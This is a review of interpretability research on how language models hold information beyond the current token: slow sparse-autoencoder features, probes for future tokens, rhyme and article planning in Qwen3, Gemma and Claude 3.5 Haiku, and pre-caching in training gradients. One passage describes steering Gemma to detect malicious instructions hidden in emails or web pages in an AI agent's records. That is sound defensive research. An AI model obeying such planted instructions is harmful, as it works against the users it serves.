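Training sets λ separately for each feature to improve reconstruction. After training, most features' states decay quickly. The median λ was 0.125 in Pythia-160M and 0.338 in Pythia-12B. Among the slowest 1% of Gemma's features, the slowest example that Luo and colleagues describe has a λ of 0.918, so its state would halve about every eight tokens without new activations.

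In two-dimensional plots, the states of the slowest features grouped text by subject more clearly than the raw hidden states did, but the tool produced those states by combining information from many tokens. In one text that joined four subjects, the similarity between these states was 0.57 higher for tokens on the same subject than for tokens on different ones. For the activations of the same features before the tool combined them, the difference was only 0.03. Most of the 0.57 difference therefore came from the tool combining information across tokens, not from any single hidden state.

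A simpler control suggests that standard autoencoders lose less information than their feature descriptions imply. Luo and colleagues took a standard autoencoder's activations on Gemma and replaced each one with a running average, using λ = 0.9 for every feature. A probe with access to all the features then identified the current subject with a score of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.79 without averaging and 0.83 for the new autoencoder. The standard autoencoder's clues to the subject were spread over many features and several neighbouring tokens. The new autoencoder had the advantage of concentrating these clues, and it still scored 0.80 with only the slowest 1% of its features, compared with 0.64 for a random 1% of the averaged standard features.

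### Slow features and abstract ones

How long a feature stays active doesn't show how abstract it is. A feature for text inside quotation marks might stay active for a whole paragraph, while one for a speaker changing their mind might be active at only a few scattered words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) object to the temporal autoencoder's premise for this reason in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reporting that features for concepts commonly activate at scattered positions rather than on adjacent tokens.

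Der and colleagues instead average the hidden states over a whole message in a conversation and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the averages. They tried this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, which they chose for its clear contrast, the model claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. A feature from the averaged states had the description "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the leading token-level features concerned only digits and numerical reasoning. In systematic tests, another language model judged that features from the averages described messages more completely than the strongest token-level features in 79.7% of comparisons. The token-level features were better for picking out the right message from ten, at 95.0% against 73.9%, because they preserve distinctive details.

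Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether features depend on particular words in *Beyond Token Scale*. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on Qwen3.5-9B, including a temporal one and one that reconstructs the average hidden state over 32 to 512 tokens. Then they searched each autoencoder's features for one that detects backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan for another. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" is backtracking without the usual cue "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" has the cue but no backtracking.

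When Wang and colleagues removed the cue words from passages of backtracking, the feature from the averaged states still detected 66% of the passages, while the standard and temporal autoencoders' features each detected less than 5%. The temporal autoencoder had been the best at detecting reasoning in the original passages, but training it for smoothness had evidently not made its backtracking feature independent of the cue words. This matters for studies that already rely on such features. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, uses a temporal autoencoder to track "reasoning features" while a model learns to solve mathematics problems.

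Wang and colleagues also checked 1,000 random features from each dictionary. For each feature, they took ten passages that strongly activated it, each from a different document, and counted the feature as high-level if at least six shared a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. By this test, 17.2% of the features from a standard autoencoder were high-level, compared with 34.8% from the one trained on averages. Changing the tool roughly doubled the share of apparently abstract features in the same layer of the same model, although most features failed the test in both cases.

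### What steering adds

To test whether these features affect the output, Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with 30 of them. Another language model graded the resulting text on whether it contained the intended concept and was coherent. High-level temporal features did better than Matryoshka features on the two measures combined. When steered at a high strength with a temporal feature for medical case reports, the model produced a report about a 42-year-old smoker. With the nearest Matryoshka feature, it produced a long string of digits.

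The directions of these features therefore have the expected effects on what the model writes. However, steering applies the same push at every token, which suits features trained to stay active across neighbouring tokens. The group also includes features that are not abstract. One of the 30 is described as "words related to Colorado or colon", which are similar in spelling but not in meaning, and its number places it among the high-level features.

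Luo and colleagues tried an intervention over a longer distance. Gemma read records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page, and was then asked whether to flag each record. Before Gemma answered, they moved its hidden state along a direction built from slow features that had helped a probe detect the instruction. This raised Gemma's preference for "yes" over "no" more than directions from standard features did, even when the question came 350 tokens after the instruction. Because they inserted the signal at the question, the experiment shows that Gemma can use it there, but not that Gemma had kept it for those 350 tokens.

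## Whether models represent words they have yet to write

A board position or a topic follows from text the model has already read. A word the model has yet to write doesn't appear in that text, although the text may make it likely. Researchers can often decode such words, or facts about them, from hidden states. It is harder to show that this information affects what the model writes before it reaches those words.

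### Decoding the next few tokens

After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the open model GPT-J writes "New York City". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-J's hidden state at "in" already contains "York" as well as "New". They trained linear probes to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. They also copied the hidden state into the same model as it processed unrelated text, to see whether it would then write "New York City".

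Copying worked poorly when the unrelated text was an ordinary phrase, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", so Pal and colleagues replaced the phrase with ten input vectors trained to make the model produce the later tokens. The model's token after next then matched the original run more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that uses only word-pair frequencies. Hidden states from the middle layers gave the best results, whereas the next token was easiest to read from the last layer.

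The task was easier than it sounds. Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which excluded much of the least predictable text. When the model was less than 30% confident in its next token, the method found the token after that 26% of the time, compared with 95% when the model was more than 90% confident. The second run also received the tokens in between, so "New" was already there when the model had to produce "York". The linear probes did not receive those tokens, and on the most common kind of token they were at most about half as accurate.

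Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text to predict tokens further ahead, using models' own continuations of 1,200 passages. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than predicting from token frequencies alone.

Hidden states could still contain information about text eight tokens away, despite this result. For Qwen3-32B, such a probe has 5,120 × 151,936 weights, or about 778 million, but the training passages supplied only about 105,000 examples. Predicting the exact token is also a demanding test, because a hidden state might indicate that the next clause will be about money without indicating which word will come eighth.

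How far ahead a model's hidden states contain information about later tokens also depends on the task. In *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained models about the size of the smallest GPT-3 model. They compressed groups of hidden states into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes shared, rather than using probes. When the model had to write a route through a graph, its states before the answer contained information about tokens beyond the next one. On text from an artificial grammar, the states contained information mostly about the next token. The models also kept some information about correct continuations they did not write.

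### Decoding properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked in a model's hidden states for broader properties of the text to come. They recorded the states for the prompt, before the model wrote its answer. From those states, small nonlinear probes predicted the length of the answer, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, which of four animals would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. Other probes predicted whether an answer would be correct.

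In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes beat random guessing on every classification task, and the predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the real ones. The probes also worked, though less accurately, on prompts from a different dataset. Within each model family, they did better on larger models. When the probes predicted the animal in a story, accuracy was high at the start of the answer, fell in the middle and rose again shortly before the animal appeared.

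Random guessing is a weak baseline, because the prompt alone carries a lot of information about the answer. A request for an essay usually gets a long reply, so a probe can predict length from the kind of request. A fairer baseline would be a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe a related experiment by Pochinkov, who took hidden states from models about to start a new paragraph and tried to decode that paragraph's topic. They object that successful decoding, in this experiment or in Dong and colleagues', does not demonstrate planning. For example, if a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, ..., a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the model needs no plan because it can always add two to the last number.

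Hanna and Ameisen also repeated the animal experiment. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. For Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, close to the original result. They then paired prompts that had led to different animals and copied the last token's hidden states in every layer from one run to the other. If those states determined the animal, the story should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It switched in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and in most cases the animal did not change.

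The patched run could still attend to the rest of its own prompt, which may have been enough to suggest the original animal. A probe could predict the choice from the last token, but that token had little influence on it. The words before the animal were not specific to it either. One model wrote "a small, curious fox", but many other animals can be small and curious.

### Forward and backward planning

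Hanna and Ameisen therefore reserve the term "latent planning" for a representation that does two things. It must cause the model to write a particular word or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write words in between that prepare for it (backward planning).

Backward planning can be expressed as a comparison of probabilities. Suppose that strengthening the representation of a word t changes the words before it from c to c′. The new words prepare for t if

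P(t | c′) > P(t | c),

where both probabilities come from the model without the strengthened representation.

Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference between forward and backward planning with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A hidden state at "Texas" may already contain "Austin". If removing this information stops the model from writing "Austin" later, that is forward planning. The example involves no backward planning, because "is" would follow "The capital of Texas" whatever the capital was.

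The distinction also matters for explaining how training produces these representations. When a text leads up to a particular word, information about that word helps predict the words before it, so the loss on the very next token can reward backward planning. But having "Austin" available at "Texas" does not help predict the next word, "is", so it needs another explanation, such as pre-caching.

### "An" before "accountant"

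English articles provide a simple test, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word that has yet to appear. If an article comes next and a noun follows it, the correct probability of "an" is

P("an") = Σ P(w),

where the sum runs over all nouns w that begin with a vowel sound. Suppose the sentence so far is "Someone who handles financial records is", and the next noun will be "accountant" with probability 0.7 or "bookkeeper" with probability 0.3. A model with this information gives "an" a probability of 0.7 and has a loss of 0.36 nats if "an" comes next. A model that only has the overall frequency of "an", say 23%, has a loss of 1.47 nats.

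Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 such descriptions of professions and objects and tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They report results for "a" and "an" separately because only 105 of the answers take "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. Every model wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never wrote "an". The 4B model sometimes wrote "an" where it was required, the 8B model did so more often, and only the 14B model did so in more than 80% of cases.

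Not knowing the answer does not fully explain the smaller models' failures. In a second task, the prompt described five dogs and stated that four of them had left, and the model had to continue "Now there", for which the correct continuation is "is 1". Small models could work out the number but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find out how the larger models choose the article. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of one of the model's MLPs and reconstructs that MLP's output as a sum of a few features. Researchers can then trace how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the output. In the 14B model, a feature for accountants was active at "is", before the article and the noun, and it activated other features that favour "an".

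They then tested whether these noun features affect the article. They counted a feature as relevant if it was active at "is" and either it directly made the expected noun more likely or that noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. When the model had chosen the right article, they set these features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell in the cases that required it. When the model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so these models had at least part of the mechanism. Boosting the same number of random features did not help.

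Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a". This makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and needs information about the noun mainly to override that default.

Most of the noun features' effect on the article passes through intermediate features, including those that favour "a" or "an". A simpler explanation would be that the accountant feature directly raises the probability of "an", perhaps because the two often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while holding all other features fixed, so that only direct effects on the output remained. Removing the noun features then did much less harm, and boosting them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it.

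Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word split into several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen consider this less plausible for "is 1 dog", where they found similar features for the number and interventions on those features also changed the verb. Either way, the hidden state contains information about a token beyond the next one, and that information affects what the model writes next.

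The mechanism appeared less clearly in Spanish and Chinese. In Spanish, where "el" or "la" depends on the gender of the coming noun, even the best model got at most 60% of the "la" cases right. The models had few features for the expected noun, and changing them had little effect. Chinese nouns require particular measure words, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one noun with those for another in ten sentences, the measure word changed as expected in about 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. About half of this effect remained when they allowed only direct effects, so the evidence for intermediate steps is weaker in Chinese.

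### Rhyme words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An article usually comes just before its noun, so these tasks require the model to look only slightly ahead, but a rhyme can influence a whole line. In 2025, a team at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completes couplets. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in open models in *What's the plan?*.

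After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, since "like a starving" suits an animal rather than a habit.

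The team also took features for "green", which did not rhyme, from another poem and inserted them. The model then wrote a line ending in "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break produced the chosen ending in 70% of cases.

These experiments provide strong evidence that the model has information about a word it has yet to write. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so a trace of the first line's sound could not explain a switch from one to the other. The changes in earlier words also suggest that the model plans backward from that word. However, the team found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems it examined. Maar and colleagues also point out that the evidence comes from a few examples in a single closed model, so outside researchers cannot reproduce it.

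### Late rhymes in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen3, using 985 opening lines on 43 topics. The 14B model completed about 60% of the couplets with a full rhyme, and about 80% with at least matching vowels. But its internal process looked quite different from Haiku's.

The Qwen3 models showed little sign of a planned ending when they began the second line. Near the end of the line, they activated features that mark an approaching line end. These features directed attention back to the last word of the first line, and attention then copied information about its sound into the current hidden state. In all but the smallest model, activating these features early made the rhyme appear more than two words early. In a sample chosen for successful rhymes, suppressing the features reduced the success rate from 100% to less than 20%.

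Hanna and Ameisen then tried to change the second line's rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line. They suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and inserted strengthened features from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of the new lines ended in the new rhyme. This meets the researchers' condition for forward planning, although the models rhymed unreliably even without the intervention.

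However, the new lines did not suit the new rhyme better than the original lines did. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the new one and asked the model to complete each. With the intervention still active, the model was about equally likely to add the new rhyme to either line. Without the intervention, it ended the new line with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time. In the two larger models, the intervention changed the wording more than random sampling would, but the changes did not clearly lead up to the new ending.

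A minority of the couplets showed planning over a few words. In these cases, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in unrelated children's stories, the models sometimes wrote phrases that suited the target word, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". Larger models did this more often, but even for the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and prepared for it.

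### Where the rhyme information is

Ma and Rui compared two positions from which a model could get the rhyme, the last word of the first line and the line break after it. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but for the largest models, the rhyme probes at the line break did far better than the probes for ordinary text eight tokens ahead. The advantage of the line break over the first token of the second line tended to grow with model size.

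Patching gave different results. In one version, Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states at a single position, in all layers, with those from a first line that ended in another rhyme. The table shows the share of completions that switched to the new rhyme for some of the 14 models.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
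| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the line break. Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time and found that the last word determined the model's rhyme in the early layers. The effect moved to the line break around layer 30 and peaked at 63% in layer 33. Steering with average differences between rhymes gave the same pattern. When they steered at the line break in layers 30 to 40, 85% to 95% of completions switched rhyme.

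Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of these heads directed at least 95% of their attention to the last word. Changing any one head had no measurable effect. When they fed all five heads information from the other rhyme, 57% of completions switched, which was about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect. At layer 33, the share that switched varied from 40% to 90% among the five pairs of prompts, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

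Maar and colleagues steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhymes, they averaged the hidden states from 85 first lines, and they steered at a single token with 1.5 times the difference between two averages. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. The two studies agree on Gemma-3-27B and on the importance of the last word in the other models they both tested, though Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2. Size alone cannot explain the difference between models, since Gemma-3-12B is larger than Gemma-2-9B and did not use the line break.

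Even Gemma-3-27B does not depend entirely on the line break. When Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to just the last word or just the line break, the model still rhymed well. It failed only when they blocked both. In Gemma-2-9B, they found two attention heads that attended to both positions throughout the second line. These heads mostly affected the output at a few points, usually towards the end of the line. In four examples, patching only these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering.

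The position of an intervention affects what it can prove. Changing the hidden state at the last word of the first line may simply change what that line appears to end with. A model that improvised its second line and looked back for a rhyme only at the end would then switch rhymes too, so the experiment would reveal information about an earlier word rather than a later one. At the line break, the model could prepare an ending, but it could also store a copy of the earlier sound, and changing that copy could change the rhyme too.

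Steering a model between two words with the same rhyme is a better test. Maar and colleagues tried to make Gemma end a line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, by steering at the line break. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 points in Gemma-3-27B, a smaller effect than steering towards a different rhyme had. The steering vectors came from only a few first lines that strongly suggested one of the two words, so they may also have encoded subject matter, such as darkness.

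### Whether the line prepares for its rhyme

Maar and colleagues report backward planning in every model they tested, including the Qwen3 models in which Hanna and Ameisen found little. They took second lines that a model had written to rhyme with a first line, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to supply the missing word. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" originally ended in "trick", to rhyme with "brick" in the first line. Without the first line, the model could recover the rhyme only from the wording of the second.

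All 23 models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. For lines they had written under steering, they supplied a word with the new rhyme at a similar rate. For example, steering Gemma-2-9B towards words like "light" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed" and "golden" make "light" likely even without the first line.

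The two studies overlap in the models they tested, so the disagreement must come at least partly from their methods. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the model's context, which favours the old rhyme whatever the second line contains. Their main comparison also kept the intervention active, which favours the new rhyme in both lines. Either influence could hide a modest effect of the wording. They also changed only the sound features their search had identified, and they say the search missed many. Maar and colleagues changed the hidden state along the full average difference between rhymes, which may have affected the line more broadly.

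However, the test by Maar and colleagues does not show how early the preparation begins. Because they removed only the final word, a model that selected "night" just before writing "in the" would pass. Such a late choice would fit both the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found and the late effect of the two heads in Gemma-2-9B. Most plausibly, the smaller open models often select an ending a few words in advance, not at the start of the line.

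The studies also report different results for "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues asked questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale" and steered the model from one answer towards the other, usually at the last word of the question. Steering shifted the share of "a" and "an" in the expected direction in all 23 models, the smallest of which had 1 billion parameters, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models never wrote "an". The prompts may explain part of the difference, since Maar and colleagues began each one with two solved examples, with the answers "a bicycle" and "an airplane".

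Their steering vectors could also have affected the article directly. Each pair of answers had one noun that takes "an" and one that takes "a", so the average difference between them may have contained information about the article. Unlike Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, this one did not control for direct effects. It is good evidence that the hidden state at the question affects the coming article, but weaker evidence that it does so through the noun.

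Maar and colleagues addressed this problem in a small test on Gemma-3-27B, which had to complete "Now there" with "are 3" after a question about lost keys. Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never continued with "1", so the verb alone could not have produced the new number. Steering worked better in this example than across the test questions whose answer was 3, where it changed the verb in only 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. In the other direction, it changed the verb in 52.8% of cases but never the number.

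### Effects of size and further training

Both forward and backward planning improved with size in Qwen3, and forward planning appeared first. The largest models of known size in these experiments had 72 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was released in 2024. Weak backward planning in a 14B model is therefore poor evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

Further training after next-token prediction has mixed effects. Maar and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions rhymed more consistently than their base versions and scored higher on most measures of planning, though the base models still showed both forward and backward effects. In Hanna and Ameisen's article task, base Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters chose "an" correctly slightly more often than the instruction-tuned versions, so the ability does not seem to depend on instruction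 tuning. But in the verb task, the base models could work out that one dog remained, while only the larger instruction-tuned models reliably wrote "is" before the number.

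## Which part of the training signal creates non-local features

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", next-token training can teach a model to encode "Austin" in its hidden state at "Texas", even though the next word is "is". This can happen because the later loss on "Austin" also depends on what the model computed at "Texas".

### How a later loss reaches an earlier hidden state

Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, meaning the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. The calculation runs backwards through everything that affected a prediction, including attention. Suppose an attention head at position j gives a weight of aⱼᵢ to an earlier position i. The head then adds aⱼᵢWhᵢ to the hidden state at j, where W is a matrix of learned weights. If g is the gradient of the loss at j with respect to the head's output,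 the hidden state at i receives the signal

aⱼᵢWᵀg,

plus a term for its effect on the attention weights. A position that gets no attention from later ones receives no signal from their losses.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, which mixes these signals together. To separate them, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give each position i its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. If ℓᵢ is the loss on the token after position i, the full gradient is the sum over all positions of

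∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σⱼ﹥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The first term improves the prediction at position i, and the rest change the computation at i to improve later predictions. A text with 64 predictions has 64 terms for the immediate next token and 2,016 for later ones. But in training checkpoints of Pythia-410M, Wu and colleagues found that the combined gradient of the immediate terms was consistently larger than that of all the later terms.

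Computing "Austin" at "Texas" because it lowers a later loss is an example of pre-caching. Wu and colleagues propose an alternative, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, in which later positions reuse features computed to predict the immediate next token. For example, the information that this sentence is about a capital helps predict both "is" and the city's name that follows.

janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, had already described this route through attention, and argued that a model will give up some accuracy on the next token if this helps enough with later ones. The post also points out a limit to the incentive. During training, the next token comes from the text whatever the model predicted, so the model gains nothing by predicting tokens that would make the rest of the text easier. Later losses can therefore shape hidden states without rewarding the model for steering the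 text.

To measure how much pre-caching matters, Wu and colleagues use myopic training, which drops the terms for later tokens. The model still attends to earlier text, but the gradient calculation treats the earlier hidden states as fixed numbers. A myopic solution is a set of weights θ̃ that satisfies

θ̃ = argmin_θ Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ).

If all earlier positions use θ̃, no other weights would do better at the current one. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches such a solution under conditions that include a strongly convex loss, which real networks do not have. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. If this gap is small, breadcrumbs are enough for good predictions.

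### A task that requires pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which breadcrumbs should fail. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It must output

yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0, and
yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if zₙ = 1.

The sine of 10xₙ is useless at position n but may be useful at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can pre-cache it by computing one sine per position in the first layer, then use attention to add up ten of them in the second. Without pre-caching, the second layer must gather ten raw numbers and compute all their sines at once, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

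The table gives the average error (Huber loss) divided by p, because only a fraction p of positions require the sum. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

| p | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |

The ordinary models learned the task, while the myopic ones did barely better than always giving the same answer. At p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions will use a given sine, but the ordinary model's error was less than a tenth of the myopic model's.

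Linear probes confirmed where the computation happens. After the first layer of the ordinary models, a probe could decode the current sine but none of the earlier ones. After the second layer, it could decode the earlier ones too. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear correlation.

Multiplication also seems to benefit from pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models to multiply numbers of up to eight digits, padded with zeros to a fixed length. The ordinary model got 99% of products right when multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, and the myopic model got 26%. They then trained new models on numbers of up to five digits and varied the padding. Extra zeros add no information, but they give a model more positions where it can compute something for later use. Padding to ten digits instead of five made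 the ordinary model more accurate, but reduced the myopic model's accuracy on two five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the myopic model learned no useful computation at the zeros and had more trouble finding the relevant digits in the longer input.

### The myopia gap in ordinary text

The result was different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 nats per token, and the myopic model, which had no training signal to prepare for later tokens, reached 3.40. A third model, which could not use any earlier positions, had a loss of 5.33. Using earlier context therefore reduced the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model achieved 94% of that reduction.

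The myopic model did better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier text to use, and then fell behind. We would expect this if pre-caching uses some capacity that could go to the next token but helps with later ones. To estimate how much pre-caching hurts next-token prediction, Wu and colleagues trained another model that took its earlier hidden states from the frozen ordinary model, so it could use all its capacity on the next token. Its loss was 3.26, 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. The trade-off that janus predicted seems to exist, but it is small at this model size.

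These experiments support breadcrumbs mainly for short texts. A 64-token passage is too short to test what a model prepares for use a thousand tokens later. The average could also hide a large benefit for the few tokens that depend on distant text.

Model size also matters. Wu and colleagues further trained eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 10 million 64-token passages, using either ordinary or myopic training. The gap in loss between the two methods grew with model size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. janus reports a similar trend from informal experiments with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures.

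The Pythia models had already been through ordinary training, which makes their gaps hard to interpret. Myopic training may have left intact some features that originally formed through pre-caching, in which case the measured gap is too small. The models may also not have finished adapting to the new training, which would make the gap too large. The trend is reasonable evidence that larger models pre-cache more, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

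### Three sources of training signal for one feature

A myopia gap describes a whole model. It cannot tell us why a particular feature, such as the colour of one disc in Othello, appears in a particular hidden state. Rofin and colleagues address this by choosing one hidden state, at layer k and position i, and computing the gradient twice, once normally and once with that state held fixed. If ∇ℓⱼ is the normal gradient of the loss at position j, and ∇*ℓⱼ is the gradient with the state fixed, the full gradient has three parts:

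| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Direct | ∇ℓᵢ − ∇*ℓᵢ |
| Pre-cached | Σⱼ﹥ᵢ (∇ℓⱼ − ∇*ℓⱼ) |
| Shared | Σⱼ ∇*ℓⱼ |

Holding the state fixed removes every path through it, so each difference isolates the signal that passes through the state. When we add the three parts, the starred terms cancel, leaving exactly the ordinary gradient.

Suppose a model computes "Austin" at the word "Texas" while reading "Texas is Austin". The direct part of the training signal doesn't encourage this, because the next word is "is". The pre-cached part comes from the later loss on "Austin". The shared part can come from other positions, such as those in the list "Texas Austin, Ohio Columbus", where computing "Austin" at "Texas" improves the next prediction. Because the model uses the same weights everywhere, it may then compute "Austin" at "Texas" in other sentences too. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

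The shared part includes every signal that bypasses the chosen hidden state, including pre-caching signals at other positions. A large shared part therefore does not show that a feature could have formed without pre-caching.

Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on two small tasks. In the first, called Majority, a text starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three and continues with ten tokens drawn from the most frequent of them. Until the tenth position, the next token is random, so tracking the most frequent token doesn't help predict it. In the second task, Conditioned Majority, the second half of the text instead contains the token that most often came right after "A" in the first half. The natural solution resembles the copying circuit for A B C. One attention layer marks each position that follows an "A", and the next layer counts the tokens at those positions.

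Rofin and colleagues trained models myopically to remove pre-caching and used separate weights for the two halves of the text to remove circuit sharing. With both removed, the useful features in the first half were hardest to detect with probes. Restoring either one made them easier to detect. All the models solved Majority with at least 96% accuracy on the first answer token. On Conditioned Majority, ordinary models got at least 99% right but myopic models only 76%, whether or not the halves shared weights. Marking the positions after "A" never directly helps predict the next token, so without pre-caching, nothing in training pushes the model to form the first step of the circuit.

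In natural language, by contrast, the previous word is a good clue to the next one, so attention heads that record the previous word can form from the direct signal alone. Copying heads can then use what they recorded. This may be one reason Wu and colleagues found such a small gap for GPT-2.

### Measuring influence over a training run

Removing a signal changes the whole course of training, so Rofin and colleagues also measured what each part contributes in an ordinary run. They first train a model and fit a linear probe with direction w for the feature of interest. The mismatch between a hidden state r during training and the hidden state r* of the finished model is

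R = ½(w·r − w·r*)².

The influence of a part of the gradient is the rate at which a training step along that part reduces R. For example, if the probe's reading is 0.5 now and 2 in the finished model, R is 1.125. If a step along the direct part alone moved the reading to 0.6, R would fall to 0.98, so the direct part would have positive influence. A part that moved the reading away from 2 would have negative influence.

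Rofin and colleagues then repeat the entire training run with the same starting weights and data order, and add up the influences over all the steps. They need the second run because the probe's direction is known only after the first run finishes. Their models use Adam, an optimiser that carries momentum from earlier steps and scales each weight's update. To keep the split exact, they track momentum separately for each part and apply the same scaling to all of them.

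The totals only approximate the change, because the calculation assumes that each training step is very small. They also measure progress towards the finished model's direction, so they could miss a feature that first formed along a different direction and moved later.

### Othello squares that do not affect the next move

The method may explain why Othello models tend to merge boards with the same legal next moves but still retain much of the full board. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on random legal games. They counted an occupied square as relevant if flipping its disc would change the set of legal next moves. At every layer, linear probes read relevant squares better than irrelevant ones, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

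The influence totals suggest why. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each part.

| Part of the gradient | Relevant squares | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For irrelevant squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero. The model still learns these squares through the other two parts, but the total signal is weaker. This makes sense because a disc that has no effect on the current move may determine which moves are legal two turns later, and the same kind of disc is relevant in many other positions.

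Most of the measured influence on irrelevant squares was shared, and only a small part was pre-cached. But when Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello model myopically, its training was less stable, it predicted moves less well, and probes recovered much less of the board. These results could be compatible because the shared category is broad. Pre-caching at other positions may help build the circuits that compute the board state, and the method would count that contribution as shared at the position under study.

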